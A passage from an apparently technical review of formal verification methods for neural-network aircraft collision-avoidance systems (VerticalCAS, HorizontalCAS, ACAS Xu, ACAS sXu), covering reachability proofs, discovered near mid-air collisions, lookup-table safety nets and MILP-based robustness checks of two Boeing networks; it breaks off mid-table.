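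For VerticalCAS, the closest reachable intruder was 390 feet above or below when τ reached zero. Julian and Kochenderfer continued the analysis past that point because an intruder might then fly alongside at the same speed. The reachable set stopped changing 29 seconds later. Every further step would reproduce the same set, so the proof holds for all later times.

Verifying HorizontalCAS took much more computation, with 74.1 million cells, 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours of processor time. Julian and Kochenderfer also had to train its networks on the intruder's x and y position instead of distance and bearing, because converting between the two at every step made the bounds too loose. The analysis guaranteed a separation of 1,046 feet when the aircraft lose vertical separation.

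### How the proofs break

These proofs depend on narrow assumptions about how the aircraft move. The developers of such a system weight manoeuvres by their probability when they compute its lookup table. Reachability analysis counts every possible manoeuvre, however unlikely, so Julian and Kochenderfer had to assume less variation than the developers had. In the basic VerticalCAS proof, the pilot responds to a first climb advisory by accelerating at exactly 12.2 feet per second squared.

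They then loosened the limits on deviation until the proof failed. VerticalCAS tolerated a deviation of 5 feet per second squared either way, with a guaranteed separation of 101 feet, just above the 100-foot limit. At 6 feet per second squared, the guaranteed separation fell to 12 feet. The basic proof for HorizontalCAS assumes that the intruder flies perfectly straight and the ownship turns at exactly the advised rate, and even a slight deviation made a near mid-air collision reachable. Julian and Kochenderfer trained new networks from a table that penalised alerts less. These networks stayed safe with deviations of 0.2 degrees per second, but they alerted more often.

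The VerticalCAS proof failed when the pilot could take up to three seconds to respond, apparently because of a real defect. If the intruder is just above, the network advises a descent. A pilot still following an older advisory climbs instead and passes above the intruder, so the network reverses and advises a climb, which the pilot may again follow too late. A rule that blocks a second reversal restored the proof. HorizontalCAS had a similar weakness when position errors of 5 per cent of the distance were allowed. In many cells, both a strong left and a strong right turn became possible, so the network could alternate between them until the aircraft met. Julian and Kochenderfer suggested the same kind of remedy but did not report a proof with it.

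As with single advisories, a yes-or-no answer doesn't give the probability of a violation. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) therefore develops probabilistic guarantees, using networks based on VerticalCAS. Such guarantees would be closer to what a safety assessment needs.

### Reducing an encounter to one advisory

Some properties of a whole encounter can also be proved without following it step by step. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) define an advisory as "safeable" if the ownship can follow it until the next advisory and still avoid the intruder afterwards. To test this, they compute the two most extreme paths that comply with the advisory for one second. From the end of those paths, they apply the strongest available advisory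 in the same direction and the strongest reversal. If either prevents a near mid-air collision, the original advisory is safeable.

Suppose a network issues a safeable advisory whenever one exists. A safeable advisory will then still exist a second later, and the network will again issue one, so an intruder that starts in a safeable position never comes too close. The condition concerns only one output at a time, so a tool such as Reluplex can check it once straight segments replace the curved boundaries of the regions.

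Julian and colleagues checked nine VerticalCAS networks, larger ones with six hidden layers of 45 units, and found counterexamples in 3,957 of 42,032 queries, or 9.4 per cent. In about two-thirds of the counterexamples, the network advised "clear of conflict" when it should have issued an alert. Many of the others are weak evidence of danger. In some places the region where climbing is unsafe and the region where descending is unsafe meet at a single point, so the network would have to switch advisories at exactly that point, which no trained approximation will do. Julian and colleagues proposed checking only positions where at least two advisories are safeable, which leaves the network some room to switch.

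The same difficulty arises in a much simpler system. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 16 units on a two-dimensional avoidance game. Only 185,000 of 23.2 million cells were critical, meaning that the network could still take the right action but had to do so at once. The solver proved the network safe in 21,400 of the critical cells and found counterexamples in over 90 per cent of the rest. Random play visited a critical cell in only 9.9 per cent of scenarios, so testing could easily have made the network look safe.

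*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) extends the idea using a rule for vertical collision avoidance that Jeannin and colleagues had already proved. The rule lists the permitted advisories in each state, and any system that obeys it is guaranteed to be safe with no time limit. Teuber and colleagues turned the rule into a requirement that the network choose a permitted advisory wherever the guarantee applies. They handle the curved boundaries exactly and list every region where the network violates the requirement.

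Teuber and colleagues checked VerticalCAS networks for encounters with level-flying intruders and found that the two used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe. The networks for the other six alerting advisories were unsafe, each with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples. In one case, the network reversed a climb advisory to a descent, and a near mid-air collision followed six seconds later. The check left out "clear of conflict", the advisory behind most of the earlier counterexamples, which is a large gap in the two safe results. The six unsafe results do not contradict Julian and Kochenderfer's proof, which concerned smaller networks and a pilot who responds to each advisory in one set way.

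### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the 45 original ACAS Xu networks over almost their full operating range, with ownship speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second and intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200. Their assumptions favour the system. The intruder flies straight, both speeds stay constant, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows every advisory exactly and immediately. Each encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the range at which the system activates.

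Following all such encounters forwards would take an enormous number of cells. Bak and Tran instead start from the near mid-air collisions, a much smaller set, and work backwards. They also change the system slightly by rounding the positions, speeds and headings before the network receives them. The network can then receive only a finite number of inputs, so running it on each one shows exactly what it does, without a verifier that reasons about its layers.

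The analysis divides the near mid-air collisions into 1,267,200 small sets, each with a particular last advisory. For each set, it computes exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier if the ownship was following that advisory. It then runs the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier states and keeps only the states in which the network would have issued the advisory. It repeats these steps, going back one second at a time. If no earlier states remain, the near mid-air collisions in that set cannot happen. If it reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, it has found a complete path from a legitimate start to a near mid-air collision.

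Such a path might exist only because of the rounding, so Bak and Tran replay it with the original networks. If the aircraft then miss each other, they halve one of the rounding steps and try again. They had intended to prove the system safe, but within about a minute the analysis found near mid-air collisions that also occurred in the unrounded system. The paper describes four encounters in detail.

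| Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Altitude | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | Same | The system advises a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the aircraft still come within 309 feet |
| 114 | 1,100 | Same | The ownship has cleared the intruder's path, and the system turns it back |
| 964 | 1,198 | Different for the first 75 seconds | The system keeps advising right turns, and the aircraft are 498.5 feet apart when they reach the same altitude |
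| 111 | 390 | Same | Late in a 159-second encounter, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right |

The second encounter is the most troubling for a system meant to keep aircraft apart. If both aircraft had flown straight at their starting speeds, they would have passed about 4,300 feet apart. The advisories brought them within 254 feet of each other. The third encounter is barely a violation, since 500 feet would have counted as safe.

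The first three cases deserve less weight than the fourth because the intruder flies at 650 knots or more, which is faster than airliners cruise. The fourth involves an intruder at about 230 knots and a slow unmanned aircraft, a combination that could easily occur. Bak and Tran have a likely explanation for it. The network receives the intruder's bearing as an angle from −180 to 180 degrees. When an intruder crosses directly behind the ownship, this number jumps from one end of its range to the other, although the real situation has hardly changed. In the fourth case, the advisory switched at exactly that moment.

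Simulation would have found some of these problems but not shown their extent. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters at equal altitude, and each batch contained 17 near mid-air collisions on average. In all of these collisions, the intruder flew at 928 feet per second or faster and the ownship at 452 or slower. The backward analysis found equal-altitude cases with an intruder at 390 and cases with an ownship at 882. For aircraft that start at different altitudes, the simulations found only about one unsafe encounter per 14 batches.

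Bak and Tran did obtain a proof for ownship speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. It applies to the rounded system, so a manufacturer would have to build the rounding into the product for the proof to cover it. The proof also checks the separation only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at such speeds can cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than a second, so the proof would need to cover the time between checks before anyone relied on it.

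The backward steps can be computed exactly because the aircraft's motion is linear under a fixed advisory and there are few inputs. According to *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), no scalable method yet computes backward reachable sets directly for neural controllers in general, so it proposes algorithms that approximate them. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) distinguishes the states that may lead to a target from those that must. To prove that an aircraft avoids a collision, the computed set has to include every state that may lead to one, and it can include other states too. A proof that the aircraft reaches a goal requires a set containing only states that must lead there.

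### Why a proof and a collision can both be right

The difference in networks is probably not the main reason that HorizontalCAS was found safe and ACAS Xu unsafe. When Bak and Tran repeated their analysis of the ACAS Xu networks with the speeds Julian and Kochenderfer had used, 200 feet per second for the ownship and 185 for the intruder, they proved the rounded system safe in about a minute.

Most of the disagreement therefore comes from the range of speeds. In all four of Bak and Tran's detailed counterexamples, the intruder is faster than the ownship. In the HorizontalCAS proof it is slightly slower, and Julian and Kochenderfer could not complete a proof even for equal speeds, which they attributed to approximation errors. The starting distances also differ, since the HorizontalCAS analysis covers intruders up to 50,000 feet away, while Bak and Tran start beyond 60,760 feet. The HorizontalCAS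 result establishes safety for only one pair of speeds out of a very large range, so it does not show that networks of this type are safe in general.

The same caution applies to a set of tests that all had good results. In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues defined ten closed-loop properties for the five networks that ACAS Xu uses when both aircraft are at the same altitude. Each property covers one encounter on a collision course, such as a head-on approach or an intruder closing from the left. The speeds and headings are fixed, and the ownship may start anywhere in a strip 10,000 feet wide and 400 feet long. The system issues an advisory every two seconds.

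Two tools, NNV and nnenum, verified all ten properties. Both represent sets of states as star sets, shapes defined by a centre, several directions and linear limits on how far the set extends along them. When different parts of a set lead to different advisories, the tools follow each part separately. On average, NNV took 39 hours per property and nnenum less than three minutes, making nnenum about 800 times faster. NNV divides the starting strip in advance, while nnenum divides it only where necessary. NNV also computes bounds for the nonlinear equations of the aircraft's motion, while nnenum fits a linear approximation to simulated flights. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues give no error bound for that fit, so some of nnenum's speed may come from a weaker guarantee.

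The two tools did not analyse quite the same system either. In two of the ten encounters, they produced different advisories at one step. When an intruder overtook the ownship, the two simulated ownships ended up an average of 243 feet apart laterally. Both versions were safe, but an authority would want to know which one matched the aircraft.

None of the ten encounters lies in the region where Bak and Tran found near mid-air collisions in their same-altitude simulations, with the intruder flying faster than 928 feet per second and the ownship slower than 452. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues say their cases are not meant to cover all states. In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) later proposed eight problems of increasing difficulty, building up to full coverage. The easiest varies only the intruder's starting position, and the hardest varies the position,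 heading and both speeds. Sheikhi and Bak considered the hardest too difficult for the tools of the time.

A complete proof of that problem is impossible for these networks anyway, because the property is false. Sheikhi and Bak ran a million random simulations of it at equal altitude and report a collision rate of 0.0008. Their column heading calls this a percentage and their caption a number per million, but only the percentage makes sense, since a million runs cannot produce a fraction of a collision. The rate is therefore about eight per million encounters, close to the eleven per million in Bak and Tran's simulations. When the intruder turned steadily instead of flying straight, the rate rose to about 410–600 per million. Both of the larger studies that looked for proofs over many speeds or starting positions assumed the intruder flew straight.

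### ACAS sXu for small drones

Memory is even more limited on small drones, for which the FAA is leading development of a separate variant, ACAS sXu. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues trained 50 networks on the horizontal table of an early prototype. The networks take up 792 kB, compared with about 2 GB for the table, and match it in 94.4 per cent of its states.

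Irfan and colleagues first tested local robustness. They grouped neighbouring table entries with the same advisory into boxes. For 45 networks, they sampled about 1 per cent of the boxes and measured the share of each box's volume in which the network provably gave that advisory. The median network scored 99.7 per cent and the worst 67 per cent. Low robustness at some points doesn't necessarily lead to a collision, since later advisories may correct an early mistake. They therefore then used the forward analysis that Julian and Kochenderfer had developed.

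The analysis was inconclusive with 6.9 million cells. With 34.6 million, it proved that the aircraft are at least 1,000 feet apart horizontally when they lose vertical separation. The analysis was also run on the original lookup table and with small deviations in both aircraft's turn rates.

| Allowed deviation in turn rate | Separation proved for the networks | Separation proved for the table |
|---|---|---|
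| None | 1,000 ft | 781 ft |
| 0.1 degrees per second | 819 ft | 410 ft |
| 0.2 degrees per second | 475 ft | 280 ft |

At 0.1 degrees per second, there is still a proof for the networks but not for the table. Irfan and colleagues conclude that replacing the table with networks does not appear to reduce safety. This is encouraging, but the figures are minimum separations guaranteed by an approximate method. They show that the networks are easier to verify, perhaps because they vary more smoothly. The actual separations could still be larger with the table.

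The choice of speeds is a more serious limit. The analysis assumes 186 feet per second for the drone and 142 for the intruder, so the ownship is again the faster aircraft. A small drone will often meet much faster crewed aircraft, and Bak and Tran's results suggest this is the harder case. The fine analysis took about four hours for each of the 50 networks, so covering all 72 speed combinations in the prototype table would take roughly 14,000 hours of computing time. A computing cluster could do this, although speeds between the table's values would still need separate treatment.

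### What a result about a prototype is worth

A manufacturer could object, largely correctly, that none of these networks will fly. Julian and colleagues state that VerticalCAS is not the ACAS Xa system for real aircraft, and Julian and Kochenderfer call VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS notional examples inspired by early versions of ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu. Engineers have flight-tested ACAS sXu, but with its lookup table rather than a neural network. The collisions Bak and Tran found are therefore not evidence of a fault in any fielded version of ACAS X.

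These encounters do not establish that the neural networks caused the failures. Bak and Tran do not report replaying the encounters with the original table, which may have caused some of the failures itself. For example, the limited range at which the system starts to act was a design choice that any accurate copy of the table would share. The jump in the bearing angle is more likely to be a problem with the network, and using x and y positions as inputs, as HorizontalCAS does, would remove it.

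The objection also applies to the proofs. A retrained network is a different function, so an applicant would have to repeat the analysis on the final weights, using the actual aircraft's speeds, pilot delays and sensor errors. A single counterexample would not necessarily rule out approval either. Designers of collision-avoidance systems usually compare the number of near mid-air collisions with and without the system over many simulated encounters, and a system can greatly reduce that number while causing a few collisions of its own. Bak and Tran's second encounter is such a case, and a safety assessment would have to estimate how often such cases arise in real traffic.

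## Backing a collision-avoidance network with a lookup table

It is unclear whether the near mid-air collisions found with the ACAS Xu networks would also have happened with the original lookup table. An applicant can avoid this question by promising only that the aircraft will always receive the advisory in the table. Trained networks reproduce most of a table but rarely all of it, so the aircraft must also carry the table's entries for the states the network gets wrong, an arrangement engineers call a safety net.

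Carrying the whole table would be simpler, but it takes too much memory. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), a study from the German Aerospace Center, puts the requirement for ACAS X at 4 GiB or more. The latest versions of GE Aerospace's flight management computer have 512 MB.

### From an encounter to an advisory

Developers build the safety net before flight by comparing the finished network with the table and storing the table's entry wherever the two disagree. In operation, a check module searches these entries first, and the system runs the network only if the search finds nothing.

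The German study built safety nets for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. Its HorizontalCAS has 40 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and eight values of τ, and each network has its own store. For example, the previous advisory might be weak left and τ 12 seconds, with the intruder 11,600 feet away at a bearing of 21 degrees and its heading differing from the ownship's by −170 degrees.

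1. The system selects the network and store for weak left and τ = 10 seconds, the nearest available value.
2. It rounds the other inputs to the nearest point of the table's grid: 11,000 feet, 18 degrees and −171 degrees.
3. It searches the store for this point. If the point is there, the system issues the stored advisory and stops.
4. If not, it runs the network on the rounded inputs and issues the advisory with the best score.

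The correctness of the result doesn't depend on how good the network is. A worse network only makes the store larger.

The table also gives the verification a complete specification, because it prescribes an advisory for every state on its grid, whereas the ten properties that Katz and colleagues wrote cover only selected situations. Developers who use the table cannot easily excuse a mismatch with it the way the developers of the ACAS Xu networks excused the violations of property 2. They can even train and test the network on the same data. This would normally hide poor performance on new inputs, but the system rounds every input to a grid point that the developers have already checked.

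### Checking whole regions

Damour, de Grancey and colleagues introduced the method in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), but with a different check. They divided the state space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring grid points. For each box, they used a verifier to determine whether the network could issue an advisory that the table gives at none of the corners. If the table gives strong left at every corner, for example, the network must issue strong left everywhere in the box.

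The check covered 304,000 boxes. DeepPoly, a fast but incomplete bound-propagation tool, ran first and took about 15 minutes. Two exact solvers, Reluplex and Planet, then ran for two days or more on the boxes DeepPoly couldn't decide. Every box without a proof went into the store.

Christensen and colleagues report that the networks in the two best designs agreed with the table in 95.4 and 95.8 per cent of cases. The networks took up 122 and 218 MB, while their stores took up only 162 and 39 kB. The network sizes are puzzling because the first design has six hidden layers of 50 units, which need about 53 kB, so 122 MB would hold more than 2,000 such networks.

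The stores are small partly because the check covered only τ = 0, with the ownship at 438 feet per second and the intruder at 414. The full table has twelve values, and so 11 intervals, for each speed. Covering all speeds would therefore take 121 times as many boxes, or about 36.8 million. Damour and colleagues argue that the speeds they checked are usually the worst case, because the decisions for slower aircraft are similar. But the ACAS Xu networks accept speeds of up to 1,200 feet per second, so the argument does not cover most of the range.

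Overall agreement is also a poor guide to performance in dangerous situations. Beyond 10,000 feet, about 95 per cent of the table's advisories are "clear of conflict", so a program that always issued that advisory would score about 95 per cent there. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five of the original ACAS Xu networks with the table. The networks matched it in 92 to 99 per cent of the states where it gives "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 per cent of the states that require a turn. Some of these mismatches may arise because the networks' developers trained them on an early prototype of the table, while Boniol and colleagues used the operational version.

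### The German study of 2026

In *Towards Certifiable AI in Aviation*, Christensen, Zaeske and colleagues (2024) proposed storing single grid points instead of boxes. The 2026 study uses this approach and tests which network design gives the smallest system. It compares networks with 2, 3, 5 or 7 hidden layers and 25 to 200 units per layer. It also compares ReLU units with two alternatives: LeakyReLU, which lets through a small fraction of a negative sum, and GELU, which replaces ReLU's sharp bend at zero with a smooth curve.

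Networks with three to five layers of about 50 to 100 units each worked best. Adding layers increased the storage needed, while widening them mainly made results vary more between training runs. ReLU performed better than both alternatives, although LeakyReLU often performs better in general benchmarks. Christensen and colleagues suggest that ReLU's sharp bend suits a table whose advisories change abruptly.

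The training target mattered more. Earlier networks learned the table's score for every advisory. Training networks instead to output 1 for the correct advisory and 0 for all others cut the median share of states left to the store by at least a factor of ten, particularly for small networks.

The final networks have 100 units per layer, in three layers for HorizontalCAS and five for VerticalCAS. Training took about 77 and 269 hours.

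| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points in all subsystems | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Agreement of networks with table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of store | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |
| Total | 4.8 MiB | 222.8 MiB |
| Time per advisory on a workstation processor | 20 µs | 46 µs |

In the comparison of designs, the share of states left to the lookup table was typically 10 to 100 times smaller for the VerticalCAS networks than for the HorizontalCAS networks, but in the final systems it is larger. The first figure is a median and the second an average, so one or two badly trained networks out of nine could explain the difference.

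Speed is unlikely to be a problem. The system needs one advisory per second, and each computation took less than 50 microseconds on the workstation. Avionics computers are much slower, but Boniol and colleagues timed the original ACAS Xu networks on four small embedded boards and never measured more than 17 milliseconds.

### Inputs between the grid points

An aircraft is almost never exactly at a grid point. The 2021 check covers the space between grid points, while the 2026 check covers only the points and relies on rounding for everything else. The grid is coarse in places. Bearings in HorizontalCAS are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can place an intruder 11,000 feet away about 860 feet to one side of its true position.

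Christensen and colleagues say that the original table-based systems interpolate the scores instead of rounding to the nearest grid point, which can change the advisory. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Suppose that "clear of conflict" scores 10 and weak left scores 12 at a bearing of 0 degrees, and that they score 30 and 14 at 9 degrees. For an intruder at 4 degrees, rounding uses the scores for 0 degrees and gives "clear of conflict". Interpolation gives scores of about 19 and 13, so the advisory is weak left. Boniol and colleagues, however, describe the real ACAS Xu as using the nearest grid point. An applicant would have to check the standard, because a safety net that rounds is not equivalent to an approved system that interpolates.

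The 2021 check doesn't guarantee exact agreement either. In about 13 per cent of the boxes, the table gives different advisories at different corners, and the check allows the network to issue any of them anywhere in the box. The network could, for example, issue strong right at a corner where the table gives strong left. Neighbouring boxes usually rule this out, because each corner belongs to several boxes and the network has to satisfy the condition in all of them, but they may not where a region of the table is only one grid point thick.

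Rounding the inputs leaves a finite number of them, so developers can repeat the whole comparison on the avionics computer and catch any advisory that changes because that computer rounds its calculations differently. Checking all VerticalCAS states takes about half an hour at the measured speed, and would take two days on a computer a hundred times slower. A proof over continuous regions is harder to repeat on the target hardware.

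### Whether the network saves memory

Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB needed for ACAS X. The HorizontalCAS safety net is about 860 times smaller and the VerticalCAS one about 18 times smaller, and both would fit into 512 MB. But the tables they compressed are also much smaller than 4 GiB. A list of the correct advisories, at one byte per grid point, would take about 2 MiB for HorizontalCAS and 35 MiB for VerticalCAS, in both cases smaller than the corresponding safety net. These lists leave out the scores, but so do networks trained to output only 1 or 0.

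Each VerticalCAS entry now takes about 280 bytes but could be stored in 17. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact file format would reduce the total to about 20 MiB. For HorizontalCAS, the networks alone are larger than the list.

The saving could still be real at full scale, where the tables are far bigger. HorizontalCAS uses a single speed for both aircraft, while the standard for ACAS Xu covers 0 to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a similarly fine grid over the full range would have 1.2 billion states per subsystem, about 22,000 times as many as the current grid. For ACAS Xa, the factor is about 32. They therefore present their sizes as a demonstration of the method, not a forecast for a product.

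If the networks still got 0.35 per cent of the states wrong across 40 subsystems of 1.2 billion states each, storing corrections for those states would take about 3.5 GB, even at a compact 21 bytes per entry. That is far too much for a 512 MB computer. The operational tables that Boniol and colleagues describe are smaller, with nearly 90 million states for each of the five previous advisories, so the corrections would take only about 33 MB at the same error rate and entry size. The second estimate is more relevant to an applicant who wants to reproduce the existing tables, though networks may well make more errors once the speeds vary.

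Boniol and colleagues compressed the tables without any network, using binary decision diagrams. These resemble flow charts of yes-or-no questions about the binary digits of a grid position. If two branches lead to the same remaining questions, the diagram stores those questions only once. The five operational tables take up 944 MB each, including the scores. The diagrams need 1.8 to 2.8 MB each, or about 12 MB in total, and reproduce every advisory exactly. On the four embedded boards, they took 3 to 7 microseconds on average.

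For encounters with one intruder, this removes most of the reason for using a network. With several intruders, ACAS Xu combines the scores for each one, and neither the diagrams nor the German networks contain scores. Networks that learn the scores, such as those of Damour and colleagues, might still be useful there, but their developers would also have to check that the scores are accurate enough, because a network can choose the same advisory as the table even when its scores are inaccurate.

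### Whether the table is right

Christensen and colleagues describe the output of their safety nets as 100 per cent correct, meaning that it matches the table. The table itself comes from an optimisation based on a model of how aircraft move, and it has not been proved safe.

Boniol and colleagues checked the ten properties from 2017 on the operational tables and report that four (1, 2, 5 and 7) fail for at least two of the five previous advisories. These failures are weaker evidence against the tables than they seem. Properties 1 and 2 concern scores, which the diagrams do not contain, and Boniol and colleagues do not explain how they translated the two properties. Properties 5 and 7 fail only for previous advisories that Katz and colleagues had not applied them to.

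The result for property 7 suggests that network 1-9 is wrong to advise a strong turn despite a large vertical separation. The operational table never advises one there when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", though the prototype table may have differed.

A system with vertical advisories provides stronger evidence. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues compared the conditions under which they had proved an advisory safe with the then-current version of ACAS X, and found that the two conflicted in some cases. The developers may have changed those entries since, but a safety net built from that version would have reproduced them all.

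Authorities have not required a proof for the table. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report*, which covers a change to ACAS Xa, compared the system with its predecessor in simulated encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the FAA has accepted ACAS Xa, and it has been approved for European airspace since March 2025. An applicant whose system matches an accepted table exactly can reasonably argue that the existing evidence still applies. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022) sets out a certification argument for ACAS Xu along the lines of the draft industry standard.

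A safety net that makes the network match the table exactly also removes any improvement the network might offer. Katz and colleagues note that a network can sometimes outperform the table because its output varies continuously. For small drones, Irfan and colleagues could guarantee larger separations with networks than with the table the networks came from.

In the presentation *DEEL AI Certification workgroup*, Pagetti (2022), one of the researchers behind the 2021 safety net, calls ACAS Xu the "simplest situation" because the developers have a "golden truth" to compare the network with. Developers of a camera-based system have no table of correct answers for every possible image, so they cannot find all the network's errors in advance and store the corrections.

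## Two Boeing networks for obstacle recognition and landing rejection

Developers who have no table of correct answers can still check local robustness around individual examples whose correct answer they know. *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* (Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, 2021) does this for two networks that Boeing had built for a US defence research programme. One recognises obstacles in camera images, and the other takes eight numbers and estimates whether a landing aircraft will collide with a vehicle on the ground. The group, from Imperial College London and Boeing, checked both networks with a verifier called Venus.

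### Turning a network into a mixed integer program

Venus is sound and complete for ReLU networks. It turns the search for a counterexample into a mixed integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Gurobi, the commercial optimiser that Katz and colleagues compared with Reluplex, then looks for a solution, and any solution it finds is a counterexample.

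As in Reluplex, only the ReLU units need special treatment. Venus first uses a form of bound propagation to find limits l and u on each unit's weighted sum z. If these limits don't already force the unit on or off, Venus adds a switch δ, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities for the unit's output a, which Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis*, write as

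a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·δ, a ≤ z − l·(1 − δ).

Engineers call this the big-M encoding, after the large constant M that simpler versions use in place of the limits.

If a unit's sum z lies between −2 and 1 and happens to be −0.5, its output a should be 0. With δ = 0, the third inequality gives a ≤ 0 and the first gives a ≥ 0, so a is 0. With δ = 1, the fourth inequality requires a ≤ −0.5, which contradicts the first, so a = 0 is the only solution.

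*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that the four inequalities describe the unit exactly whenever the limits are valid. If the limits are too narrow, the verifier may report a false proof. For example, if the sum can reach 1.5 but the program sets the maximum at 1, the program leaves out inputs that the network can receive. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) makes the same point about choosing M too small.

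Limits that are too wide keep the result correct but slow the optimiser down. The optimiser first lets every δ take any value from 0 to 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program that it can solve quickly. In the example, δ = 0.5 then allows an output of up to 0.5 instead of 0. With limits of −20 and 10, letting δ vary in this way would allow an output of up to 6.5. If even this relaxed problem has no solution, the property holds. Otherwise the optimiser uses branch and bound, fixing one δ after another at 0 and then at 1.

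Venus reduces the number of cases by looking for units that depend on each other. Suppose a unit in the next layer computes c − a, where a is the output of the unit above and lies between 0 and 1, and c is another output that lies between 0 and 2. Since c − a can be negative, the second unit needs its own switch. But when the first unit is off, a is 0 and c − a can't be negative, so one of the four combinations of switches is impossible. Venus finds such dependencies while the optimiser is running and adds them as further inequalities. Like PyRAT, it can also divide the input ranges.

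### The obstacle recogniser

An aircraft may meet kinds of obstacles that its neural network never saw in training. Boeing wanted a network that would flag these as novel instead of assigning them to a known class. The company collected image sequences of ground vehicles, people and aeroplanes, trained the network on the vehicles and people, and held back the aeroplanes to test how the network responded to a new class.

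The network takes a colour image of 255 by 255 pixels, or 195,075 numbers, and produces scores for "vehicle" and "person". A final step scales the two scores to add up to 1. The system reports a vehicle if the vehicle score reaches one threshold, and a person if the person score reaches another. Otherwise it reports a novel object.

This is a weak definition of novelty. Because the scores add up to 1, an object counts as novel only when the network is undecided between a vehicle and a person. If both thresholds were 0.9, for example, the vehicle score would have to be between 0.1 and 0.9. An aeroplane that looks much more like a vehicle than a person can easily get a high vehicle score. Aeroplanes were also the only novel objects in the test, so the results are little evidence of whether the network would recognise animals or fallen cargo as novel.

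Boeing chose the thresholds to balance two kinds of error. The system reported 20 per cent of known objects as novel (the false alarm rate), and its overall error rate was 30 per cent.

The network has about 100,000 units but, going by its published layout, only about 10,300 weights and biases, which is fewer than a single ACAS Xu network has. Most of its units are in two convolutional layers, which apply the same small sets of weights at many positions in the image. The existing version of Venus ran out of memory or time before it finished writing the program for this network. Kouvaros and colleagues therefore changed Venus to use the fact that each unit in these layers depends only on a small patch of the layer before. In the first layer, a patch contains 75 numbers.

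They picked 20 images at random from those the network classified correctly. They checked local robustness around each at three values of ε, with a two-hour limit per query.

| Maximum change ε | Proved robust (average time) | Counterexample found (average time) | No answer in two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 (42 minutes) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 (45 minutes) | 2 (81 minutes) | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 (70 minutes) | 10 |

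The 60 queries would take about 77 hours to run one after another. Kouvaros and colleagues write that a longer time limit would allow Venus to certify the remaining images, because Venus is complete. But it may instead find counterexamples, as it did for every query that finished at ε = 0.01.

The changes are also very small. The paper does not give the scale of the pixel values, but developers commonly use 0 to 1. An ordinary camera image has 256 brightness levels per colour, so neighbouring levels are about 0.004 apart on that scale, and changes of 0.0001 and 0.001 are smaller than one level. Unless the system resizes or otherwise processes its images first, the sets covered by the 26 proofs each contain only one image that the camera could record, the original. A change of 0.01 can move a value by two levels, which a person would hardly notice, and Venus proved nothing for changes of that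 size.

In one counterexample at 0.01, the network changed its classification of a vehicle to "novel object". This error may be fairly harmless, because the system would still have reported an obstacle. Reporting a novel object as a person could be worse if the aircraft relies on people moving out of the way, but a robustness check treats both errors the same.

A more important limitation is that the network had classified all 20 images correctly, so the results don't apply to the 30 per cent of images that it gets wrong. The sample is also small. Even with 20 successes out of 20, as many as 14 per cent of the correctly classified images could fail the same check, at 95 per cent confidence.

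### The landing-rejection network

At an airport without a control tower, no controller keeps the runway clear for arriving aircraft. Boeing's second network estimates the probability that a landing Cessna 208 Caravan, a single-engine turboprop, will collide with another vehicle. Its eight inputs are the two position coordinates, heading and speed of both the aircraft and the vehicle. Boeing generated the training data in a two-dimensional simulation of an area 10 kilometres by 10 kilometres, labelling each state by whether the run ended in a collision.

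The system runs the network separately for each vehicle. If any probability exceeds 0.75, the aircraft abandons the landing and makes another approach.

The network has two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units. Its output unit converts a weighted sum s into a probability p with the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which Venus does not support. Because p increases with s, it reaches 0.75 exactly when s reaches ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10. Venus can therefore compare s with that number instead of computing p.

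Kouvaros and colleagues took 50 simulated states that did not lead to a collision and 50 for which the network had correctly predicted a collision. They allowed all eight inputs to change by up to ε at once.

| Maximum change ε | Safe cases proved robust | Collision cases proved robust | Collision cases with a counterexample |
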